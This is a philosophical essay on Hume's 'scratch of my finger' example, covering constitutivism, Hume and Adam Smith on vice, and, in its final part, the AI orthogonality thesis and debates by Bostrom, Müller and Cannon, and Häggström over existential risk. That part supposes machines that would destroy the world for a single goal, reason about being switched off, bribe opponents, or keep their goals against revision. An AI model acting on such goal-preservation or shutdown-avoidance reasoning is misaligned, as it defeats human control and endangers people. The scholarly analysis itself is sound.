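In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) explains that constitutivists need to establish both that the requirements of rationality and morality follow from what it is to be an agent and that people cannot avoid being agents. Without the second claim, these requirements would be like the rules of chess, which bind only people who have a good enough reason to play. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) attributes most of the view's present influence to Korsgaard and Velleman.

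Korsgaard, who also argued that reason could not require people to take the means to their ends unless it required some ends, tried to derive such ends in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from an impulse and consider whether to act on it, so they need reasons for what they do.
2. They get their reasons from their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as mother, friend or doctor.
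3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but she must have some, or she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
4. She needs them because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being a creature that acts on reasons. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so if her humanity gives her reasons, it gives other people reasons too, and theirs gives reasons to her.
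6. She must therefore value the humanity of everyone.

The argument rules out the preference only at the fifth step, which extends it to other people. The fourth step, that the woman must value her own humanity, might give her grounds for protecting her life, since she would die with everyone else. But if she has only an hour to live anyway, valuing her own humanity does not require her to accept the scratch. Once she has to value everyone's humanity, she can't treat billions of lives as mattering less than a scratch on her finger.

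Korsgaard's argument therefore depends heavily on its last steps. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) showed this in a reply that Korsgaard printed in the same book, using the example of a Mafioso who values himself as a man of honour and whose identity requires him to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepts that this identity gives the Mafioso real obligations, but says he would have a deeper obligation to give it up if he thought his position through. She can say this only because she believes he must value humanity in general. If her argument stopped at the second step, it would allow a woman to value herself chiefly as someone who never gets scratched.

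One objection to the fourth step is that a person can value something without valuing what makes it valuable. A doctor can value her work without valuing illness, even though her work matters only because people fall ill. Korsgaard can answer that illness merely gives doctors something to do, whereas our humanity gives our ends their value. But the source of a status need not have that status itself. A parliament can make an act illegal without being illegal. Similarly, a person's choices might make her ends worth pursuing without requiring her to value her capacity to choose.

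Korsgaard draws on Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language only one person could understand to show that reasons are public. She also imagines someone tormenting a stranger, who asks how the tormentor would like it if somebody did the same to him. Korsgaard thinks that he would not only dislike it but resent it. He would think that whoever was tormenting him had a reason to stop, and that his own humanity gave them that reason. He must then admit that the stranger's humanity gives him a reason to stop too.

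This is probably the most persuasive part of her argument, because most people resent those who hurt them. But the woman need not. If a stranger stepped on her hand to save himself from a scratch, she could hate it and fight him off without thinking that he had failed to respond to a reason. The comparison with language doesn't show that she must think this. Two tennis players understand that each has a reason to win, but neither has any reason to help the other win. Reasons can be public in the sense that everyone can understand them, even if not everyone must act on them.

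Korsgaard's requirement also applies to what people decide to do after reflection, not directly to how they feel. A woman might dread a scratch more than the end of the world but accept the scratch because she thinks she ought to. She would break none of Korsgaard's rules. Hume does not separate preferring from choosing, so he does not distinguish her from a woman who would destroy the world to avoid the scratch. Korsgaard's argument, if it works, condemns the second woman.

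### Velleman's thinner aim

Velleman attributes much less to agents. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he has no idea why. The walker will probably stop until he remembers. Velleman thinks this shows that people who act are, in general, trying to understand what they are doing. In later work he calls this the constitutive aim of action and uses it to explain what reasons are. On his account, a consideration gives someone a reason to do something if it would help that person make sense of doing it.

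It is easier to believe that everyone who acts has this aim than that everyone who acts must value humanity, but the aim rules out far less. If the woman loves her brother and wants to finish the history of her village, letting the world end to avoid a scratch would make it hard for her to understand herself, which would count against doing it. But if she knows that she has always cared about small pains and about little else, letting the world end may make more sense to her than accepting the scratch.

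In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman argues that the aim still tends to push people towards morality. People have to make sense of themselves among others who are doing the same, and over time this favours ways of life they can share. He claims only that this tendency exists, not that reason requires each person to be moral. The tendency would probably have made the woman a different person if she had been more sociable. It has little influence on her in the last hour of her life, when she can already understand what she is about to do.

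Ferrero reports that some critics, including the philosopher Kieran Setiya, think the features shared by all agents are too minimal to support substantive requirements. Ferrero leaves this objection aside and defends constitutivism against a different one, but this one is more serious for the finger example. Philosophers who include enough in agency to condemn the woman have to defend disputed steps like Korsgaard's. An aim as modest as Velleman's avoids this problem, but it allows her to choose the end of the world if she is odd enough.

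### Enoch's shmagent

The philosopher David Enoch thinks constitutivism would fail even if its supporters could derive everything they wanted from the nature of agency. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim agents must have. If Korsgaard told the shmagent that nobody can act without certain commitments, it could reply that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead, and ask why it should be an agent.

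The objection relies on the comparison with chess, whose rules can't give anyone a reason to play it. If agency is similar, its requirements bind only people who have an independent reason to be agents. The woman could then admit that an agent must value humanity but say that she doesn't care about being an agent.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from every game in two ways. Anyone who plays chess, gives it up or wonders whether to play is already acting, so agency includes all these activities. People also cannot step outside agency to consider whether it is worth taking part in, because weighing reasons is itself something agents do. A shmagent that is really arguing with Korsgaard is therefore an agent. Without being an agent, it may still make sounds that resemble an objection, but they are no more of a challenge than a trained parrot's.

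Enoch anticipates part of this reply. He suggests that someone who can't leave the game of agency could still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero agrees that this is possible in chess, where someone forced to play at gunpoint may make the same moves as a real player while only pretending to try to win. But pretending is itself an action, so a person who pretended to be an agent would be one.

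Ferrero concedes that this disarms a sceptic without proving the sceptic wrong. Other defenders of constitutivism think it can answer Enoch without appealing to inescapability. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the requirements of agency get their authority.

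Ferrero's reply to the shmagent seems good. The woman who reaches for the button is acting, and she can't excuse herself by saying she has no interest in agency. But the reply helps her critics only if agency requires something she fails to do.

Ferrero's discussion of suicide suggests that ending the world, and with it every agent, need not be an offence against agency. He says that a person who considers killing herself is still weighing reasons, and that if she decides to do it, she still has to take suitable means. She meets the standards of agency until she stops being an agent. So even though nobody can argue from outside agency, it does not follow that agents must keep themselves in existence, let alone other people. Whether avoiding a scratch could be a good enough reason to end all agency depends on what agents have to value, which returns the argument to Korsgaard's disputed steps.

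Constitutivists also have to explain how the woman can break a requirement that she must meet to be an agent. If failing to value humanity meant that she was not an agent, she could not be irrational, just as an earthquake cannot be. Korsgaard answers that agents can be defective, as houses can. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one by the standards of what houses are for. This works if valuing everyone's humanity is as central to acting as keeping out the rain is to being a house. But the woman believes what is true, considers her options and does what she decides to do, so her agency does not seem defective.

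### Opinion among philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One of the questions, in the wording that PhilPapers gives, was "Practical reason: Kantian, Humean, or Aristotelian?" Korsgaard's position is a Kantian one, and Anscombe's owes a great deal to Aristotle. About 890 people gave an answer:

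| View of practical reason | Share who accepted it or leaned towards it |
|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 38.7% |
| Humean | 30.6% |
| Kantian | 18.9% |
| Other | 16.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one view. They leave out anyone who skipped the question or did not know enough about it. The organisers assigned this question to only about a sixth of the participants, and the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

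The results are evidence of what philosophers believe, not of who is right, and we can infer little from them about the finger example. Because the question does not define its labels, a respondent who chose "Humean" might be an instrumentalist or a sceptic about practical reason, and one who chose "Aristotelian" might think that the woman's preference is irrational or only that it is vicious.

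## What can be said against the preference if it is not irrational

Someone who thinks Hume was right about reason can still condemn the woman who prefers the end of the world to a scratch on her finger. Elizabeth Radcliffe, in an article for Philosophy Press, explains that on Hume's view it is not irrational to let others be destroyed to save oneself a small inconvenience, but it is "surely vicious", by which she means that it shows a bad character.

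### How Hume would judge her

Hume asks his readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He says they will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until they notice their own disapproval. He compares vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects.

Feelings seem a poor basis for moral judgment, because people feel much more for those close to them. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume answers that people learn to correct for this. A man may be fonder of a hard-working servant than of Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. Similarly, nobody thinks a face less beautiful because it is twenty paces away. People judge someone's character by setting aside their own connection with that person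 and sympathising with those who deal with him or her.

The people affected by someone's character are usually a fairly small circle of relatives, neighbours and colleagues. The woman's character threatens everyone alive, so anyone who judged her from the point of view of those affected would sympathise with all of them. Hume allows for "a certain degree of selfishness", which he thinks inseparable from human nature. That would excuse her for pulling her hand away from a thorn, but hardly for letting eight billion people die. Her preference also threatens her own life, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume also counts traits that harm their possessor as vices.

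By Hume's reasoning, a woman who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of her finger is vicious even if she never gets the chance to act on her preference. Hume holds that people judge a character by what it tends to produce. A generous man in a dungeon is still generous, and a well-designed house pleases people who know that nobody will ever live in it.

This kind of judgment can also distinguish between Hume's three examples, which his strict account of reason treats alike. The man who ruins himself to spare a stranger slight uneasiness acts from kindness and harms mainly himself, so spectators would probably think him foolish but not wicked. The man who prefers his lesser good is imprudent, like someone who skips a dental appointment. Hume argues that if vice were a conflict with reason, all vices would be equal, since truth and falsehood have no degrees. His opponents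 can reply that two mistakes may be equally false and still differ in importance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Clarke thought it "fit and reasonable in itself" to preserve an innocent life. He could say that sacrificing billions of lives is much less reasonable than sacrificing one.

A more serious worry is that Hume's verdict depends on how people happen to feel. If everyone dreaded scratches above all else, a Humean has to accept that perhaps nobody would disapprove of the woman. But we judge even imaginary people with the feelings we have, and most of us would still be appalled by a species that let its world be destroyed to avoid a scratch.

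### Calm passions and strength of mind

Hume also has to explain why hardly anyone shares the woman's preference if reason does not forbid it. He answers that nearly everyone has other passions that oppose it, many of them so calm that people mistake them for reason.

Hume's calm passions include a general desire for good and instincts such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. Suppose a father gets up at three in the morning to feed his baby, although he longs to stay in bed. He may say that reason got him up, but on Hume's account it was kindness to his child.

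As this example suggests, a calm passion can be stronger than a violent one. The father's longing for sleep disturbs him far more than his concern for the baby does, but he still gets up. Hume calls this strength of mind. Whether the calm passions prevail depends on the person's general character and present mood, and Hume thinks nobody has strength of mind all the time.

Suppose someone holds a pin over an ordinary man's finger and tells him, truthfully, that the world will end unless he accepts a scratch. He may flinch, and his fear may grow as the pin gets closer. But he also wants to live, loves his children, wishes other people well and dislikes evil in general. Any one of these motives would probably be enough to make him hold out his finger. He would prefer the destruction of the world only if all of them were missing or weaker than his fear of the pin. This is much rarer than lacking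 one of them, because selfish people usually want to live, and people who no longer want to live often still love somebody.

Hume can therefore explain why the preference is so rare without supposing that it is irrational. His opponents can explain its rarity too, by saying that nearly everyone recognises good reasons for keeping the world in existence. The rarity of the preference doesn't show which explanation is right.

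Strength of mind also distinguishes two people we might call unreasonable. One loves her life and her family but lets the world end because she panics at the sight of the pin. She lacks strength of mind, at least for that moment. The other calmly lets the world end because she has a settled preference for avoiding the scratch. She lacks benevolence, not strength of mind, because no violent passion has overcome her calm ones.

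If Finlay is right about everyday speech, people would call only the first woman irrational, but Hume would blame the second more. He says an action is vicious only as a sign of something durable in a person's character, and a moment's panic may reveal little about what someone is usually like.

### Adam Smith's little finger

In Hume's example, the destruction of the world would also kill the man and his family, so his love of life could explain why he would accept the scratch. The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith (1723–1790) described a case in which only distant strangers die.

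In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up China, and asks how a humane man in Europe would take the news. The man would express sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps speculate about the effects on trade, and then go on with his day as if nothing had happened. If he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them.

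The blog Adam Smith's Lost Legacy (2012) objects that people usually quote only this part of the passage, although Smith goes on to reach a quite different conclusion. Smith next asks whether the same man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answers that human nature "startles with horror at the thought" and that the world has never produced a villain capable of it. AdamSmithWorks' *Moral Sentiments, Active and Passive* therefore divides the passage into two thought experiments, the first about how the man feels when he hears the news.

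Hume knows that what troubles people most does not always decide what they choose, but his sentence about the finger does not make clear whether "prefer" means being less troubled by something or choosing it. In the first sense, Smith thinks that ordinary, decent people have something close to Hume's preference where distant strangers are concerned. He does not blame them much for it, because he thinks nature wisely made people care little about those they can neither help nor harm, who would gain nothing from their anxiety. In the second sense, he thinks nobody would sacrifice the strangers, even to save a whole finger. On Smith's view, then, we should criticise the woman for being willing to let the world end, but not for losing sleep over a scratch.

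Smith thinks "reason, principle, conscience" stop people from acting on such selfish feelings, rather than benevolence, which he calls a "feeble spark". He also describes them as a judge within us, who looks at our conduct as an impartial spectator would and reminds each of us that we are only one person among many. Smith compares this with correcting for distance in eyesight. The woods and mountains outside his window look smaller than his room, and he can compare their sizes properly only by imagining himself about equally far from both.

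Much of Smith's apparent disagreement with Hume here may be verbal. Smith says that reason opposes self-love and wins, but in his theory conscience works through feeling, because people judge their own motives by whether they can sympathise with them when they imagine themselves in a spectator's place. Soon after he names reason, he says that "a stronger love, a more powerful affection" moves people. This is the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of their own characters, and Hume would call it a passion.

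Hume accepts that people say "reason requires" impartial conduct, but he explains that what they call reason is a "general calm determination of the passions, founded on some distant view or reflection". The economist Daniel Klein recalls that Hume called reason a calm passion, but this is true only of "reason" in the popular sense, not of the faculty that discovers truth and falsehood.

Hume still differs from Smith in including benevolence among the calm passions that people mistake for reason, whereas Smith thinks it is too weak to overcome strong self-love. Hume could concede this about distant strangers, because he says that people seldom "heartily love what lies at a distance from them". He would then have to say that people refuse to sacrifice strangers partly because they would disapprove of themselves if they did, which is close to Smith's answer.

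Smith also writes of "the natural misrepresentations of self-love" and of our "real littleness", which suggests that a person who puts her own finger first is mistaken. She would be if she thought she was more important than everybody else, but the woman in Hume's example need not think so. She can agree that she is only one of eight billion people and still mind her scratch more than their deaths. Smith's impartial spectator would stop her only if she also cared whether she deserved other people's contempt.

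### Whether blame gives her a reason to change

Suppose someone calls the woman wicked, and she replies that she probably is but would still rather not be scratched. A critic of Hume might object that blame expresses how other people feel about her but gives her no reason to change. If those people could show that her preference was irrational, they would be telling her that she had made a mistake.

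A Humean can reply that the person with this preference could dismiss the charge of irrationality just as easily, by saying that her preference may be irrational but she still minds the scratch more. If Hume is right that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, the charge will change her mind only if she dislikes being irrational. Hume makes a similar point against philosophers who think that moral truths bind every rational being: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He says they must also show that knowing these truths would necessarily influence every well-disposed mind, and he thinks they cannot, because we learn only from experience what influences what.

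This is a good reply about what would move her, but the critic asked what reason she has. A smoker may have a reason to stop even if no warning will ever persuade him. The critic can say that if the woman's preference were irrational, she would likewise have a reason to change it, whether or not she cared. Given her desires, that is true only if some reasons don't depend on what a person wants, as Parfit believed. A Humean who denies that such reasons exist will not accept the criticism. If they do exist, the deaths of billions of people surely give her one, and a person who condemns her for ignoring those deaths has already pointed it out. So the objection depends on whether such reasons exist, and it doesn't separately show that calling her irrational would accomplish more than blaming her.

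Some charges of irrationality can change the minds of people who are indifferent to blame. If the woman wanted to live and wrongly believed that the scratch would kill her, a doctor could probably change her mind by correcting the mistake, even if she cared about nobody else. But if she knows all the facts and there is nothing she wants more than to avoid the scratch, there is no such mistake to correct. The remaining charge, that her ultimate preference is itself irrational, appeals to none of her existing desires, so it is no more likely than blame to change her mind.

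Blame does affect most people. Hume says that a quality which makes us uneasy causes hatred when we find it in someone else and humility, a kind of shame, when we find it in ourselves. Smith adds that people want to deserve approval as well as to receive it. *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith*, also from AdamSmithWorks, treats this concern with being blameworthy, rather than with being blamed, as part of a developed conscience. Nobody will be left to blame the woman once the world has ended, so she could let it end without worrying if she feared only other people's blame. A dread of deserving blame would give her a motive to accept the scratch. Smith describes a man who still feels ashamed when he looks back on what he did, although he is certain that nobody will ever discover it.

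The woman may have no such feelings, in which case blame will not move her. She is still vicious on Hume's account, because vice depends on how spectators would feel about her character, not on how she feels about it. Hume also observes that the qualities people disapprove of tend to make someone dangerous or disagreeable to deal with. If her neighbours learned that she had a button that could end the world, they would have good grounds for taking it away, whether or not they could convince her that she had made a mistake.

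## Whether an intelligent machine could have such a preference

Writers on artificial intelligence often cite Hume in support of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final, or ultimate, goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, where each point represents a possible agent. One agent's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another's might be to make as many paperclips as possible.

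Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less any" goal because he allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that engineers could easily build them.

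A highly intelligent machine could have something like Hume's preference. Suppose an engineer builds a machine that plans brilliantly and whose only final goal is that her finger never be scratched. The machine would end the world if that were the only way to prevent a scratch.

### Why neither claim entails the other

Hume says an ultimate preference cannot be contrary to reason. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable system could have almost any ultimate preference. Either claim could be true even if the other were false.

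Suppose that nobody could understand other people well without feeling some of what they feel, and that this sympathy was always strong enough to outweigh the dread of a scratch. No highly intelligent being could then prefer the end of the world to a scratch, so the thesis would be false. But Hume could still be right that the preference is not contrary to reason, because sympathy would prevent it without making it conflict with any truth.

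Even if Parfit is right that some ultimate preferences are irrational because of their objects, the finger machine might still be possible. Bostrom discusses Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could be superb at planning, even if he lacked some sensitivity to "objective reason". An objectivist can therefore accept the thesis and call the finger machine both brilliant and irrational. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes "the objective moral good" among the goals that a very intelligent system might lack.

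For the same reason, building the machine would not settle the argument about Hume's example. A Humean could still say that the machine's ultimate goal involves no mistake, while an objectivist could say that the machine fails to respond to a very strong reason not to destroy the world.

Bostrom goes further and supposes that there are moral facts which move everyone who fully understands them. The thesis could still be true, he says, if an agent could be excellent at finding means but lack the ability to understand those facts. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, points out that this is hard to dispute because it is conditional, and reasonably asks which combinations of intelligence and goals the condition would rule out. Swindlers provide some evidence that such one-sided minds are possible, since they can be very good at predicting how their victims will feel without treating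 those feelings as a reason to stop. But this evidence is limited, because a machine that understood everything about people except why their deaths matter would be far more one-sided than a swindler.

### What writers on AI take from Hume

Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean theory of motivation, which says that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The theory would answer what *Superintelligence 9*, another forum post, calls the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover how it ought to behave, and the discovery would make it behave that way.

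The theory comes from Hume's motivational argument, but the finger example depends on his representation argument. So Bostrom's comparison does not use Hume's grounds for saying the preference is not contrary to reason.

Nor does Bostrom need the Humean theory. He gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- The machine might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
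- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- It might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers towards a goal.

The possibility of overriding desires is the easiest to accept, because people who are terrified of needles may believe that they ought to have an injection and still refuse it. An alien machine might not have a preference in Hume's sense at all. The finger machine, for example, might feel nothing when it detects a thorn, which would make it more like Quinn's radio man than like the woman who dreads a scratch. This doesn't matter to Bostrom, who mainly wants to know what such a system would do.

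*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) presents Hume as a forerunner of the thesis. It cites his view that reason is the slave of passion and adds that nobody can derive a passion by reasoning. It takes this to mean that a machine with at least human-level intelligence will use its intelligence to achieve its goals "rather than conclude that its goals are pointless".

Hume would agree that reason alone could not show an ultimate goal to be pointless. But he does not say that the goal will last. People lose passions through boredom, illness or age without drawing any conclusion about them, and a machine might lose a goal in a similar way. Everitt and colleagues also make a claim about what a machine *will* do, whereas the thesis is only about what one *could* be like. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, also a forum post, objects to inferring what machines are likely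 to want from what is merely possible.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, place Bostrom on Hume's side against Parfit and the philosopher Peter Singer. They say Parfit and Singer hope that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight, whereas Hume held that instrumental rationality is compatible with any final end. Sceptical readers of the *Treatise* would deny that Hume had a theory of instrumental rationality, but they could agree that he thought skill in finding means was compatible with any end.

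Bostrom can accept everything Parfit says about which preferences are irrational. They disagree only if Parfit thinks that anyone who reasons well enough about means must come to see what is worth wanting. Parfit's own example of the Tuesday man suggests otherwise, because the man thinks clearly and still keeps his preference.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Many writers use the orthogonality thesis as a premise in an argument that AI could destroy humanity. The other premise is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and that people could not control them. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability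 to find ways to reach a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but that the conclusion does not follow from them.

Müller and Cannon's objection bears on Hume's example because they expect a generally intelligent being to be able to reflect on and revise its goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

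They also doubt that a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous but unable to reflect in this way. They imagine a machine that plays the board game Go and has worked out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the board could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Similarly, if the finger machine can work out that ending the world would prevent a scratch, perhaps it can also ask whether preventing a scratch is worth the loss of the world.

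But the examples of the general and the chess player do not show that the finger machine would answer no. The general gives up a battle to win the war, and the chess player, an adult, loses the game so that a child can enjoy it. Each judges one goal by another, which Hume would readily accept. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes revise even their deepest goals, but most people have several such goals and can judge one by the rest, which the finger machine cannot do because it has only one.

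Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders of the thesis could say that reflecting on goals is impossible because any goal is as good as any other. They object that nobody has stated or justified this assumption. Defenders don't need the assumption, though, since they can follow Hume and call a goal vicious without saying that reason condemns it.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls the ability to pursue a goal "intelligence" and the ability to ask whether the goal deserves to be pursued "wisdom". It argues that the two must be different, because the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This won't persuade Müller and Cannon, who doubt that the thesis holds for general intelligence and could reply that general intelligence includes wisdom. But they grant that a machine could be very good at reaching goals without being able to question them, and whether such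 a machine is possible doesn't depend on what we call that ability.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) he argues that it would usually keep that goal. He imagines a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Since it has not changed its goal yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Preserving ecosystems would presumably produce fewer, so it goes on making paperclips. In the same way, the finger machine would ask whether caring about the world would prevent more scratches, find that it would not, and keep its original goal.

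Häggström allows that a machine might sometimes change its ultimate goal. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker switched to preserving ecosystems, and promise a huge number of paperclips if it did. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe other cases, including a machine that makes itself care about people so that they can trust its promises. They conclude that not every goal can survive in a highly intelligent system in every environment. They do not deny the weaker claim that almost any goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence in *some* environment.

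These cases don't show that reason can find fault with a final goal. The machine changes its goal because it will benefit from having a different one, not because it finds anything wrong with paperclips. Parfit similarly distinguishes the benefits of having a desire from reasons that come from the thing desired.

Häggström's reply shows that a machine could reflect on a goal without giving it up. Whether the machine must use its present goal as the standard is less clear. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not recognise, by some more fundamental measure of value, that preserving ecosystems was better. Häggström answered that the machine's final goal would then never have been paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer has the same weakness as Finlay's claim that people who do not take the means to an end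 have given up the end. If every change of goal shows that the old goal was never final, no example could count against the theory. Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" in his answer.

He also says that his reply would mostly fail if three things were all true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it makes such an agent act on it. He doubts that all three are true. An objectivist need not accept them all either, since Parfit's claim that everyone has a reason to avoid agony does not imply that every intelligent agent will act on that reason.

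Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that machines revising their goals might each end up with one of a limited number of final goals, instead of all reaching the same one or being able to keep almost any. This would fall short of the full agreement Michael Smith hoped for among rational people. It might still exclude the finger machine's goal, but nobody has shown which goals would remain.

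### Whether intelligence needs values

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values cannot be separated in the real world. An agent in a complicated environment has far too many possibilities to examine. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, there are roughly 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks values provide it. In animals, knowledge and values evolved together. For example, the bitter taste of a berry is both a prediction that the berry may be poisonous and an unpleasant sensation that makes the animal spit it out.

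Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from human writing. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values as well as knowledge from it, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He also thinks no machine could maximise a single goal in the open world, because the calculation would be physically impossible.

Most of this is compatible with Bostrom's claim, which is about what is logically possible. A defender of the thesis can accept Heylighen's view that separating intelligence from values is "practically highly unrealistic". Heylighen's argument from physics goes further, but it applies only to a machine that tries to examine every possible course of action. The finger machine could instead use rules of thumb, such as checking first for pins, thorns and cats.

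Even if every intelligent agent needs values, those values need not be decent. A language model trained on the writings of people who dreaded scratches more than anything else would presumably acquire that dread along with their knowledge. Heylighen himself warns that machines that evolved to copy themselves could develop values that conflict with ours.

A machine with many ordinary values, rather than a single goal, could also prefer the end of the world to a scratch. Heylighen thinks that having many values tends to prevent extreme choices, because each value limits the others. This might make Hume's preference rare in intelligent machines, much as calm passions make it rare in people, but not impossible. Heylighen also concludes that knowledge is "subservient to value", which is close to Hume's view of reason and the passions.
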